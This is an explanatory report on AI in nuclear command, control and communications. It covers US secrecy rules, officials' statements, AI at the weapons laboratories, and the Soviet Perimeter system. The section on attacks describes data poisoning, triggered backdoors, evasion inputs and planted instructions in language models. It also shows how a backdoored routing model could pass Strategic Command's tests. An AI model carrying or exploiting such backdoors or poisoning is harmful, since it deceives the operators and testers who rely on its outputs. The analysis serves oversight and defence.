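# Cyberattacks on AI in nuclear weapons programmes, and the secrecy about its use

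## Nuclear weapons systems, the AI in them and the ways it can be attacked

A nuclear weapons programme consists of the warheads, the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them, the laboratories and factories that make them, and the systems that control them. Nine states have one: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine have shown interest in using advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in their armed forces, according to a background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024). It is harder to say how much of it has reached their nuclear forces, because the workings of these systems are among the most closely guarded government secrets.

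Any software that helps to warn of a nuclear attack, or to plan one, is an obvious target for a hostile state. AI can also be attacked in ways that older software could not. The possible effects of such an attack depend on where the AI sits in the system.

### From warning to order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide and send orders to nuclear forces. In the United States, it is a patchwork of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate cited by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) divides the work of these systems into five functions, which an imagined missile attack can illustrate.

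Detection, warning and attack characterisation come first. Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, radars track the missiles in flight, and processing centres work out how many there are and where they are heading. Most planning is done beforehand by staff officers, who keep a set of strike options ready and adapt them as the situation changes. In conferencing, the president and senior advisers weigh those options over secure links. If the president gives an order, the system has to carry it to the crews, who confirm that it is genuine and execute it. The fifth function, the management and direction of forces, is continuous and includes the training, deployment and maintenance that keep the weapons usable.

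The whole sequence may take days or weeks. It may also take minutes, if a leader means to launch before the incoming missiles land.

NC3 must meet two conflicting demands, which *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls the "always/never rule". The weapons must always be usable exactly as ordered (positive control), and nobody must ever be able to use them without the president's explicit authorisation (negative control). Extra routes for orders make the system harder to cut off, but they also give a false order more ways to get through. Extra locks and checks reduce that risk, but they may also stop a real order.

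An attacker can threaten "always" by cutting communications so that a valid order doesn't get through, or "never" by forging an order. A false warning is a harder problem because it can leave both controls intact. A president who wrongly believes that missiles are on their way can give a valid order, and the system will carry it out as designed. Much of the worry about AI in warning and intelligence concerns this case.

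Most of what outsiders know about NC3 concerns the American version, and the five functions fit other states only roughly. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner describe the Russian and American networks as vast and largely inherited from the Cold War. China's network is simpler and has less old hardware, so China can add new technology faster. India and Pakistan run more centralised systems with command hubs close to their political centres, which raises the concern that a single failure could disable much of the system.

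Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. As a result, an AI program that the military bought for conventional war may end up supplying information for a nuclear decision.

### Seventy years of automation

After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an early computer network for finding Soviet bombers and steering fighters towards them. Radars sent readings down telephone lines to a direction centre, where a 250-ton computer turned them into tracks, showed the tracks to operators and sent updated target positions to the fighters. The first of these computers went into operation in July 1958, and the full network was in place in 1963. By then, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles.

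The United States built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) to detect incoming missiles, and one of its large radars was in Greenland. In a booklet for its staff there, the electronics company RCA (1965) described the system's computers as "making microsecond decisions". Their speed did not prevent false alarms. On 5 October 1960, the Greenland radar reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles, and the North American air defence command, NORAD, went to its highest level of alert. Officials later determined that the radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

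Satellites with infrared sensors joined the radars in 1970. Hays recounts that the United States came to require confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, so that one faulty instrument could not lead to a nuclear decision by itself. A list of the warning system's parts that the U.S. Senate printed around 1980 includes computers throughout the system, at ground stations and beside the sensors. Outgoing orders had their own automated network, which dates from 1963. John Borrie notes in a chapter on Cold War automation for SIPRI (2019) that this network still ran on floppy disks in 2016.

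### Rules, learned models and language models

The automation of those decades was rule-based. Programmers described what a missile launch looks like to a sensor, and the computer applied that description the same way every time. Chernavskikh counts such software as AI. It still identifies launches and trajectories for human operators to validate, and it helps combine data from many sensors into one picture, which is called sensor fusion. An engineer can read and check the rules, but somebody has to keep rewriting them as circumstances change.

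Machine learning replaces the written rule with examples. Developers give a program a large collection of recordings, each labelled "launch" or "no launch", and the program adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until its answers match the labels. No one writes the resulting rule, and usually no one can read it. The method is very good at tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as recognising a vehicle in a satellite photograph.

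Machine learning suits nuclear warning less well, because there is no data from a real mass nuclear missile attack. Another chapter of the 2019 SIPRI volume explains that machine learning for weapons in general needs plentiful data. Where real events are scarce, developers must use simulations, which are limited by their makers' model of the world.

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning models trained on very large amounts of text. Developers can then adapt them to a specialised field with comparatively little extra data. The same language model can summarise an intelligence report and draft options for a commander, whereas a machine-learning model used for warning does one narrow task with one type of signal. This breadth makes a language model much harder to test for every task users may give it.

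Two publications from September 2025 seem to contradict each other on whether AI is already in nuclear systems. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that automation and AI "have been integral to nuclear weapons systems and operations for decades". Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general familiar with the subject, sees "no evidence" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems.

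Much of this depends on what counts as AI. If rule-based software counts, Mishra and Reiner are plainly right, and their claim has been true since the 1950s. Shanahan's examples are image recognition, language models and software agents, and the claim is at least arguable for those.

Definitions settle only part of the question, though. Mishra and Reiner also list machine-learning systems among the tools in use, such as programs that predict equipment failures. And in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, told the Senate of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". In the same statement, which Hays quotes, Cotton promised to keep a human in the loop. His statement is hard to reconcile with having no intention to adopt the technology,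 so Shanahan's sentence holds only if "directly" is read very narrowly.

The use of language models is the least certain case. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. But testing a model on research problems is very different from using one in the warning chain, so their inference goes further than the evidence supports. Borrie remarked in 2019 that it would be surprising if nobody were yet applying machine learning to early warning and target identification. Like their inference, this is reasonable but unconfirmed.

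### Where AI could be useful

AI could be useful in several parts of a nuclear weapons system. In early warning, a machine-learning model could combine readings from many sensors, help to tell warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. In intelligence analysis, it could go through satellite images and other surveillance data far faster than people can. Targeting staff could use AI to keep their lists current as mobile launchers move. Decision-support software could simulate how a crisis might develop and set out possible responses for leaders and their advisers. Communications engineers want programs that can route messages through a damaged or jammed network. AI could also predict which component will fail next and monitor computer networks for signs of an intruder.

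Mistakes are far more serious in some of these jobs than in others. A wrong maintenance forecast may send a sound component to the workshop, while a wrong reading in the warning chain may reach a president who has only minutes to act on it. Borrie accepts that faster and more reliable systems could lower the risk of nuclear use by giving people better information, and Shanahan makes a similar concession about early warning. Both also worry about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily, which is probably worst when time is short.

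SIPRI (2025) argues that conventional military AI can influence nuclear escalation even from outside NC3, by shortening the time for decisions or by nudging a commander towards action with a recommendation whose reasoning is opaque. Such AI can also threaten a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, if it makes hidden forces easier to find and destroy. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI played a part in what their advisers tell them.

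### Attacks on the computer and attacks on the model

Security specialists sort attacks by the security property they violate. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define the main kinds in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to the field's vocabulary. An attack on availability denies people timely and reliable use of a system. An attack on integrity makes the system perform badly at its task and give answers that serve the attacker. An attack on confidentiality, which they prefer to call "privacy", extracts secrets such as the training data or the model's inner workings.

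*Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) gives military examples. Loss of availability might paralyse the software that manages supplies. Loss of integrity might hide an adversary's mobile missile launcher in drone imagery. Loss of confidentiality might expose a model's classified training data, which can help the attacker design the next deception. For nuclear decisions, loss of integrity is probably the most worrying, because operators may not notice false information on a screen as they would notice a dead screen.

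An attacker can achieve any of this by breaking into the computer that runs the model. Suppose an intruder steals an administrator's password and edits the reports that an image-recognition program sends to analysts. The same method would work against a payroll system, because it doesn't exploit any flaw in the model. Defenders respond with familiar measures. They search the logs, change the passwords and reinstall the software from a clean copy. Vassilev and colleagues leave such intrusions to traditional cybersecurity and concentrate on attacks that exploit how a model learns from data.

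Data poisoning happens during training. An attacker adds pictures of missile launchers labelled as fuel lorries to the training data, and the trained model then misses launchers. Reinstalling the model from the owners' copy does not help, because that copy was trained on the same pictures.

A backdoor is a more selective attack, in which the model does well in its owners' tests and errs only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. For example, a certain mark on a vehicle's roof could make the model report empty ground. The attacker needs some control over the training data to plant a backdoor by poisoning, and later some control over the model's inputs to trigger it.

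An evasion attack changes a model's input without altering the model itself. In the standard example, small alterations to the image of a stop sign cause a driving system to classify it as a speed-limit sign.

Evasion is especially relevant here because it does not require breaking into a system. A government can disconnect its warning and intelligence networks from the internet, but their sensors must still observe the adversary's territory, and the adversary has considerable influence over what they detect there.

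Attackers cannot poison a rule-based system, because it has no training data, but they can still deceive it with decoys or rewrite its code after an intrusion. Language models have their own weakness, in that they can treat a sentence that an attacker planted in a document as an instruction. A state that buys data, models or software is also exposed to supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises a supplier and the state receives a corrupted product.

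Researchers have shown that attacks on AI models work, including outside the laboratory. The defences are mostly empirical, and Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning methods lack the security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes give. Saltini argues that breaking into AI systems often takes less skill and money than building them, so even poor states and non-state groups might manage it. That seems right for commercial products, which anyone can probe at leisure, but it is less clear for a classified model. Even attacks that require the least knowledge of a model generally depend on sending it queries and studying the replies, and few outsiders could do that to a system on a closed military network. Secrecy therefore gives these systems some protection, but it also leaves the public unable to judge how well they are protected.

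Assessing any particular system requires finding out what outsiders know about its AI and what an attack on that AI could cause. The first includes whether the AI follows rules or learned from data, which function it serves, and whether the evidence for this is an official document, an inference from budgets and speeches, or conjecture. The effects of an attack depend heavily on what comes between the model's output and a decision, which might be a second sensor and an analyst with time to check, or one officer with a screen and a few minutes.

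## The United States: what the public record shows about AI in its nuclear forces

The United States probably publishes more about its nuclear forces than any other nuclear-armed state. Its commanders testify to Congress in open session, its defence department publishes reviews of nuclear policy, and anyone can request government records and challenge a refusal in court. If outsiders cannot find out how much AI US nuclear forces use, they are unlikely to find out for Russia, China or Pakistan.

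The public record shows a good deal about what American commanders want from AI, something about the AI in the nuclear weapons laboratories, and very little about which models, if any, run in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

### How the secrecy works

The oldest layer of secrecy comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The Act calls all information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons Restricted Data. Most government secrets become secret when an official decides that their release would do harm, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody writes it down or works it out. Lawyers call it "born secret", and it stays secret until the government declassifies it. An AI model trained on weapon designs may reveal parts of them in its answers, so a weapons laboratory has to guard the model as closely as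 the designs.

Officials classify most information about command and control under the ordinary system, which is set out in a presidential order. The most sensitive part is labelled Nuclear Command and Control-Extremely Sensitive Information, and a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to it. Information about an AI program that helped to plan nuclear strikes or pass on launch orders would probably carry this label.

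Under the Freedom of Information Act, agencies may withhold classified records, records that another law protects (such as the Atomic Energy Act) and the confidential business information of their suppliers. A company that sells the military a model can therefore object if an agency wants to release details of how the company built or tested it. Agencies sometimes hold back unclassified passages too. In November 2020 Strategic Command released one of its internal instructions to the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, but removed some unclassified parts because a reader could combine them to work out something classified. Officials call this the "mosaic" theory, according to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. (Peter Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute and is not the Peter Hays who wrote *On the Precipice*.)

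Spending on AI in US nuclear forces is also hard to trace. Congress and the Pentagon put some programmes, and some of the reports Congress requires, in classified annexes. The published budget is of limited help because a line for modernising a communications system need not list the cost of a machine-learning component separately from that of the radios.

The US government publishes lists of the AI it uses. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required federal agencies to post their inventories online by 28 January 2026. The form has fields for the supplier, the training data and, for the most consequential uses, whether the agency tested the system beforehand and whether it has a fail-safe. Someone assessing a missile-warning system would want nearly the same information.

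But the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory. Other agencies leave out any AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes systems for the command and control of military forces. They also leave out most AI that serves basic or applied research. The Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, does have to file, but these two exclusions probably remove most of the entries relevant to nuclear weapons.

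National security systems had separate rules from October 2024, when President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25. A framework published with it prohibited certain uses of AI, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy organisation EPIC. One prohibition barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

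President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new policy for AI in national security systems and to issue a classified annex. The new policy must include reporting requirements, so somebody in government should receive an account of the AI in these systems, but NSPM-11 does not commit the government to publishing it. NSPM-11 also does not mention nuclear weapons, although Congress had already put a policy on AI and nuclear safeguards into law in Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025.

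### What officials have said since 2018

The 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* does not mention AI. It promises new technology to display and analyse information for the president, which could mean AI or better screens. The 2022 review added a commitment to keep a human in the loop, and commanders have since repeated it in almost the same words.

By late 2024 General Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, was speaking about AI much more openly. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects several of his remarks. In October, he told a military intelligence conference that the command was "developing" AI-enabled tools to support leaders' decisions. A month later, he assured an audience in Washington that Strategic Command had nothing like the computer in *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a machine nearly starts a nuclear war. He wanted AI to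 process surveillance data that the staff would otherwise throw away and to track the state of the forces. If a president asked for options, the staff might then provide them in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

That would leave a president more time to think, unless people took the faster staff work as a reason to expect a faster decision. Software would also have helped shape the options before any human in the loop saw them.

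Air Force and Space Force officers went further at a symposium in March 2025, which TWZ attended. Major General Ty Neuman, who directs plans and requirements at the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. His main example was communications. He said future networks will offer many routes between the president and the crews, some of which an enemy may have compromised. A human operator could not tell which routes were safe, so AI would have to choose. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs and spot trends in cybersecurity data.

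Neuman was also unusually frank about the danger, saying that AI is only as good as its data and that if somebody has corrupted the data, users may have no way of knowing whether the output is sound. Neuman's answer was to keep a human in the loop. But in the communications example, AI chooses the route because no human can tell a safe one from a compromised one, so an operator couldn't check its choice either. A human in the loop is a real safeguard only if that person has another source of information to check the output against.

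Cotton's written statement to the Senate followed later that month. Besides the passage on bridging the gap to adoption, it contains an unqualified commitment, which Hays quotes, that the command "will use" AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Cotton added that this would take data scientists and advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification. Since he was still asking for the staff and platforms, the command was probably some way from having finished systems.

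The next commander said less about AI in NC3, at least at first. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* records Correll's written answers from the 2025 confirmation process. Eleven of the questions concern NC3, but neither they nor his answers to them mention AI, even where he promises to explore "all possible technologies" for modernising the network. The phrase "AI-ready" appears elsewhere in the document, where it describes software for managing the radio spectrum.

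As commander, Correll has talked about AI more freely but still in general terms. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports a speech to an intelligence conference in which Correll said that AI would help with planning, war games and spotting signs of change, but would not replace people in key decisions. Correll also said that the country was "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technologies. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that at the command's 2026 symposium in Omaha, Correll listed integrating AI alongside modernising NC3. In the reported remarks, Correll did not describe the two as one project.

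In eight years, the US government has gone from saying nothing on the record about AI in its nuclear forces to declaring that it intends to use it. In these statements, it does not name any NC3 system that runs a machine-learning model.

### AI at the weapons laboratories

The evidence is firmer for Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for American warheads. The United States has not carried out a full-scale nuclear test since 1992, so its scientists judge the condition of ageing warheads from simulations and smaller experiments. A single detailed simulation can occupy a supercomputer for a long time. Scientists save time by training a machine-learning model on the inputs and results of many full simulations, then using it to estimate results for cases they have not run. They can reserve the full simulation for the cases that look important.

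The laboratories are also adopting language models. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three laboratories, and said that part of the work would concern nuclear security. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Livermore was making its Claude models available to about 10,000 staff. In his memorandum of June 2026, Trump also instructed the Secretary of Energy to develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses the department's laboratories and computers to speed up science with AI.

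Company announcements of AI installations at government laboratories are good evidence that modern AI has reached the wider nuclear weapons programme. Companies have an interest in announcing prestigious customers, but it would be hard to invent an installation at a government laboratory. The announcements don't show whether AI is used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and they give little detail about the tasks. "Nuclear security research" would cover both a physicist using a language model to tidy up computer code and one using it to study a warhead component.

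The likely consequences of an attack are also different here. If somebody corrupted a model that predicts how a warhead component ages, scientists would have months to compare its predictions with full simulations and experiments. They might still miss a small, consistent error, especially if they used the same model to decide which cases to check. Theft is probably the more immediate danger, because a model trained on secret designs holds a great deal of information in one file.

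### Is AI already in American NC3?

Specialists seem to disagree about the role of AI in US nuclear forces. In February 2025, 30 officials, academics and other experts met in Washington for an unclassified workshop. They broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of the nuclear command, control and communications system, mainly early warning and signals processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). In January 2026 Hays wrote that there had been no explicit decision to put AI into critical decision nodes, the points where people make the most important choices. In June 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon.

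Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AI. The workshop report defines it very broadly, as the ability of a computer to do tasks that have traditionally required human intelligence. Its example from early warning is "classic" AI, meaning rule-based software, which combines data from several command centres. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the technology in existing warning systems as "semi-automated". An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget excludes software that only follows rules written by people from what counts as AI in the government's inventories. A warning program that meets the workshop report's definition could therefore be left out of those inventories.

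The workshop report finds that AI is already in NC3, and also that much of NC3 is too old to support AI in operations any time soon. These findings are consistent only if the first refers to rule-based AI and the second to machine learning.

Hays's point is narrower, since software that merges radar tracks informs a decision without being at the point of decision. The word "explicit" also matters, because AI can enter a system without anyone deciding that it should, for example in a routine upgrade or through a conventional network that also serves nuclear forces. The workshop participants expected it to spread in this incremental way.

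Asked about priorities, Scharre and Depp said that the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it in the recent campaign against Iran. They added that progress on the nuclear side had not stopped, citing AI for NC3 cybersecurity as an example. An AI program that guards a nuclear network is in one sense a small part of NC3, but an intruder would have a strong reason to deceive it.

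So these accounts can all be right, but they don't settle whether a model that learned from data already runs in missile warning or decision support. The workshop report says only that the United States is "likely exploring" machine learning, and that it is unclear whether the country is considering generative AI such as ChatGPT. The term "signals processing" is no clearer, because engineers process signals with both fixed rules and learned models. The summary of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former officials who worked on nuclear arms control, says that AI "is starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning. Former officials may know more than outsiders, but they are obliged not to reveal it, and a phrase like this is weak evidence without an example.

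Most likely, rule-based software handles much of the warning work, and machine learning is in use or on trial in supporting jobs such as maintenance and network defence. Learned models for decision support are probably still in development. The evidence for the rule-based software is good, but the claims about machine learning are inferences that a single classified programme could prove wrong.

The workshop report also lists early warning among the "low-stakes" uses of AI. That label is defensible for software that merges data by fixed rules and leaves people to validate the result, but it would be strange for a learned model in the same role, because a false warning could lead to a nuclear launch.

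### What each kind of evidence proves

People who write about this subject often treat one kind of evidence as if it were another. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, for example, uses contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI is "coming to the nuclear arsenal". One of these is a $200 million Air Force contract with the forecasting company Rhombus Power for an AI platform for "strategic decision making in defense and national security enterprises". That description may well cover nuclear matters, but it doesn't mention them. The contract shows that the Air Force agreed to buy software for senior staff, but linking that software to nuclear planning would take further evidence.

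The main kinds of evidence can be set out roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Kind of evidence | American example | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | Cotton's promise in 2025 that Strategic Command "will use" AI | The command wants AI and has told Congress so | Whether anyone has built or installed it |
| Contract | The Air Force purchase in The New Republic | A service has agreed to pay for a product | Whether nuclear staff use it, and for what |
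| Programme description | Cotton's account in 2024 of decision-support tools in development | Work has begun on a stated task | Whether the tools work or have entered service |
| Released internal document | Strategic Command's testing instruction of 2020 | The rules that staff had to follow on that date | The redacted parts, and any later changes |
| Confirmed use | Claude at Livermore | A named organisation has a named kind of AI | The exact tasks, and the defences around it |

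Ten speeches about AI in NC3 rank no higher on this list than one, because they are all still evidence of intent. Confirmed use of AI in one system doesn't prove its use in another. For example, NORAD's Pathfinder applies machine learning to air-defence radar data, but that doesn't prove that the separate missile-warning system does too.

### The instruction that Nautilus obtained

The testing instruction in the table illustrates both the usefulness and the limits of released documents. Strategic Command issued the instruction, SI 526-01, in June 2020. Nautilus had requested documents on NC3 in October 2018 and received this one two years later. It sets out how the armed services should test nuclear weapons systems and report the results, and Hayes has examined it in detail.

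Planners want to know how likely a weapon is to do the intended damage to a target. They call this damage expectancy, and they calculate it as the probability that the weapon arrives multiplied by the probability that it does the damage once there. The probability of arrival is itself a product:

probability of arrival = survival before launch × weapon system reliability × penetration of defences × (1 − probability of hitting terrain on the way)

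This formula does not account for the order to launch. Strategic Command separately measures the probability that crews receive a valid order and carry out every necessary step in time, and the services have to report this figure so that the command can identify weaknesses. In an example with invented numbers, Hayes gives a missile a reliability of 0.90 and its crew a 0.85 chance of receiving and acting on the order. The combined figure is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, but a planner who looked only at the missile would still see 0.90.

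An outsider could not have learned this from speeches. The instruction also contains a colour scale for the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos, on which 99 per cent connectivity is green and anything below 96 per cent is red. It shows how Strategic Command does its calculations, but the command redacted many of the numbers that would show how demanding the tests are, such as the required number of tests and the statistical confidence they must reach.

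None of the passages that Hayes quotes from the instruction mentions AI, and Hayes concludes that the instruction's measures do not address the ways in which AI programs typically fail. This is weak evidence about whether NC3 contained AI in 2020, because the instruction concerns testing and not the design of particular systems, parts of it are missing, and the command may have revised it since. It is better evidence about the tests. If Strategic Command had installed a learned model in the chain that year, the measures Hayes describes would not have required a specific check on it.

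The gap would matter for a program like Neuman's, which routes messages. The tests record whether orders get through in exercises. A routing model with a backdoor would deliver orders normally, and be rated green on the colour scale, until the trigger appeared. Hayes wants the command to add measures of how often an AI program misses real events or reports false ones, how well it handles deceptive inputs, and how quickly people and the program can work together. These measures would help, although a test with deceptive inputs can only cover deceptions the testers have thought of.

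### The argument over secrecy

Secrecy makes an attack harder to plan. Somebody who knows which model processes the satellite data can build a similar one and practise deceiving it. Somebody who knows the supplier can try to get into the supplier's software first, and Correll lists adversaries' attempts to compromise hardware and software among the main threats to American forces. Intelligence services do piece together harmless facts, which is the mosaic theory's reason for withholding them, although the theory can look like an excuse. A job advertisement, a contract and a conference talk might together identify a system that none of them names.

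However, this protection may be getting weaker. Trump's memorandum directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". A foreign intelligence service can rent or download many of the same models and study them for as long as it likes. The military may train its copy further on secret data, which will change the model's behaviour, but an attack that works on one model often works on closely related models.

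The main drawback of this secrecy is that outsiders can't test the systems. Independent researchers find many of the weaknesses in commercial AI, often ones that its makers missed. The government has to rely on its own staff and contractors to find them in NC3 AI. Outsiders also can't judge the quality of those internal tests, and Hayes makes the same complaint about the redacted figures in SI 526-01. The workshop participants thought that people outside government could still study, without seeing anything classified, when AI would give leaders more time to decide and whether simpler changes would do so with less risk.

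It is harder to tell how much secrecy weakens oversight. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, and the public cannot know what they ask there. Hayes calls the responsible committees "currently limp" and doubts that they supervise strictly, but offers little evidence. The senators' confirmation questions to Correll give this worry some support. The part on NC3 does not mention AI, and sensitivity alone does not explain the omission. The senators asked there for an unclassified assessment of NC3's cybersecurity, and Correll answered, so they could have asked for one about AI too.

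Access to secrets does not guarantee understanding either. In March 2019 General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, told Congress that in 27 months the command had never lost its connection to the nuclear forces. He then called this record a concern, because "I really can't effectively explain that to you". Engineers had built the system half a century earlier, out of different kinds of pathways and structures. Adding learned models that nobody can interpret will not make the next system easier to explain.

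Secrecy also affects rivals. The workshop participants feared that states would assume the worst about each other's AI, for instance that an adversary had connected its early warning to an automated launch system. A government that believed this might put its own forces on higher alert or automate them further. American officials try to prevent such assumptions by repeating that a human will always decide, but Russian and Chinese planners cannot inspect the software. Openness would only partly reduce this problem, because these planners also have reasons unrelated to AI to distrust American assurances.

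The two sides of this argument are partly talking about different information. A model's name, its training data or the threshold at which it raises an alarm would help an attacker a lot. It would be much less useful to learn that missile warning contains no learned models, or that it contains one which an independent team with security clearances has tested, though even that would tell the attacker which methods not to try. Strategic Command made a similar distinction when it released SI 526-01, which described the method but withheld many of the numbers. If it released a similar statement about AI, rival governments might not believe it, but Congress would at least have a specific claim to check.

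## Perimeter and the programmes of the other nuclear-armed states

The best-documented attempt to automate part of a nuclear launch is Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built in the 1970s and 1980s. It was meant to let Soviet missiles retaliate even if an American attack had killed the leaders who would normally give the order. Former officials have described it in some detail, but they disagree about whether a person could still have stopped it. Much less is publicly known about most of the other nuclear-armed states, some of which have offered little more than a sentence of official reassurance.

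### How Perimeter reportedly works

Much of the public account of Perimeter comes from Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. In a crisis, the General Staff, the country's highest military body, sends a radio station near Moscow a message that contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles and lets the station act without further orders. Instruments there then check whether the General Staff is still in contact and whether nuclear weapons are exploding nearby.

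If contact has broken off and the instruments register explosions, the station puts together a launch order and sends it through a buried antenna to rockets carrying radio transmitters, up to 600 miles away. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the order directly to the missiles, which launch without their crews' help.

Perimeter acts only if three conditions hold at once: somebody has switched it on, nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory, and the General Staff is silent. These conditions can be programmed as a fixed rule, so *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) classes Perimeter as a hard-coded, rules-based system. Such a system has no training data to poison, but an attacker could still try to fool its sensors or cut its communication links.

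The best physical evidence is a test on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, which looked unremarkable at the time. According to Blair's sources, the first was a transmitter rocket that relayed the order to launch the second from its silo. The two tracks fit this account well, but they can't show whether a machine or an officer started the sequence.

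When Blair published his claim, The Independent reported that other specialists thought it unlikely but by no means impossible. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former Soviet general and once deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, had already confirmed much of it in private. In December 1992 he told an American interviewer that the Dead Hand would launch all remaining missiles automatically, triggered by a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure. The interview is in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon that was not made public until 2009. Blair may have spoken to some of the same people, so the two accounts may not be independent.

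### The officer in the bunker

In Korobushin's version, the most alarming, there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Blair's version includes a small team at the radio station, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Colonel Valery Yarynich, whom the Soviet military had assigned to perfect the system, said that a person decides whether to launch. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, citing a 2009 Wired article, reports that in this version launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker. West Hawaii Today (2012) likewise calls the system "partially automatic" and dates its entry into service to 1985.

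Yarynich is probably the most trustworthy source on this point because he worked on Perimeter. Korobushin also knew the subject, having been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems. But the record of his interview comes from notes, and he spent part of it telling an American how much better the Soviet equipment was. However, much of the later writing repeats Yarynich's account from Wired, so the number of articles that describe an officer in the bunker is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

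The versions may also differ less than they seem to. The officer would see instruments indicating nuclear explosions and hear nothing from Moscow. The officer could refuse to launch, but would have almost nothing to check the instruments against.

When an interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin answered that it was not on and that the military would activate it only in a crisis. That is a good safeguard in peacetime, but it would no longer apply in a crisis, when Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch would clearly rise.

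There is also an argument that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. Korobushin said that the main Soviet plan was to launch while American missiles were still in the air. Satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not treat the attack as confirmed until radars picked it up, about 14 minutes before impact. A leader with a doubtful warning had to decide in the time that remained. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait, because retaliation no longer depended on the leader's survival. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote the Wired article, concluded that the Soviets built the system partly "to deter themselves" (quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine*, 2009). The argument is plausible, but it holds only if leaders trust the machine both to retaliate and not to start a war by mistake.

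The United States dealt with the same problem by relying on officers instead of an apparatus like Perimeter. Blair wrote that American commanders had long held the authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Those conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's.

### Russia today

Evidence about Perimeter's present state is weak. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. In 2009, Thompson said that it was "still in place" but on lower alert, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form. None of them reports that it uses machine learning.

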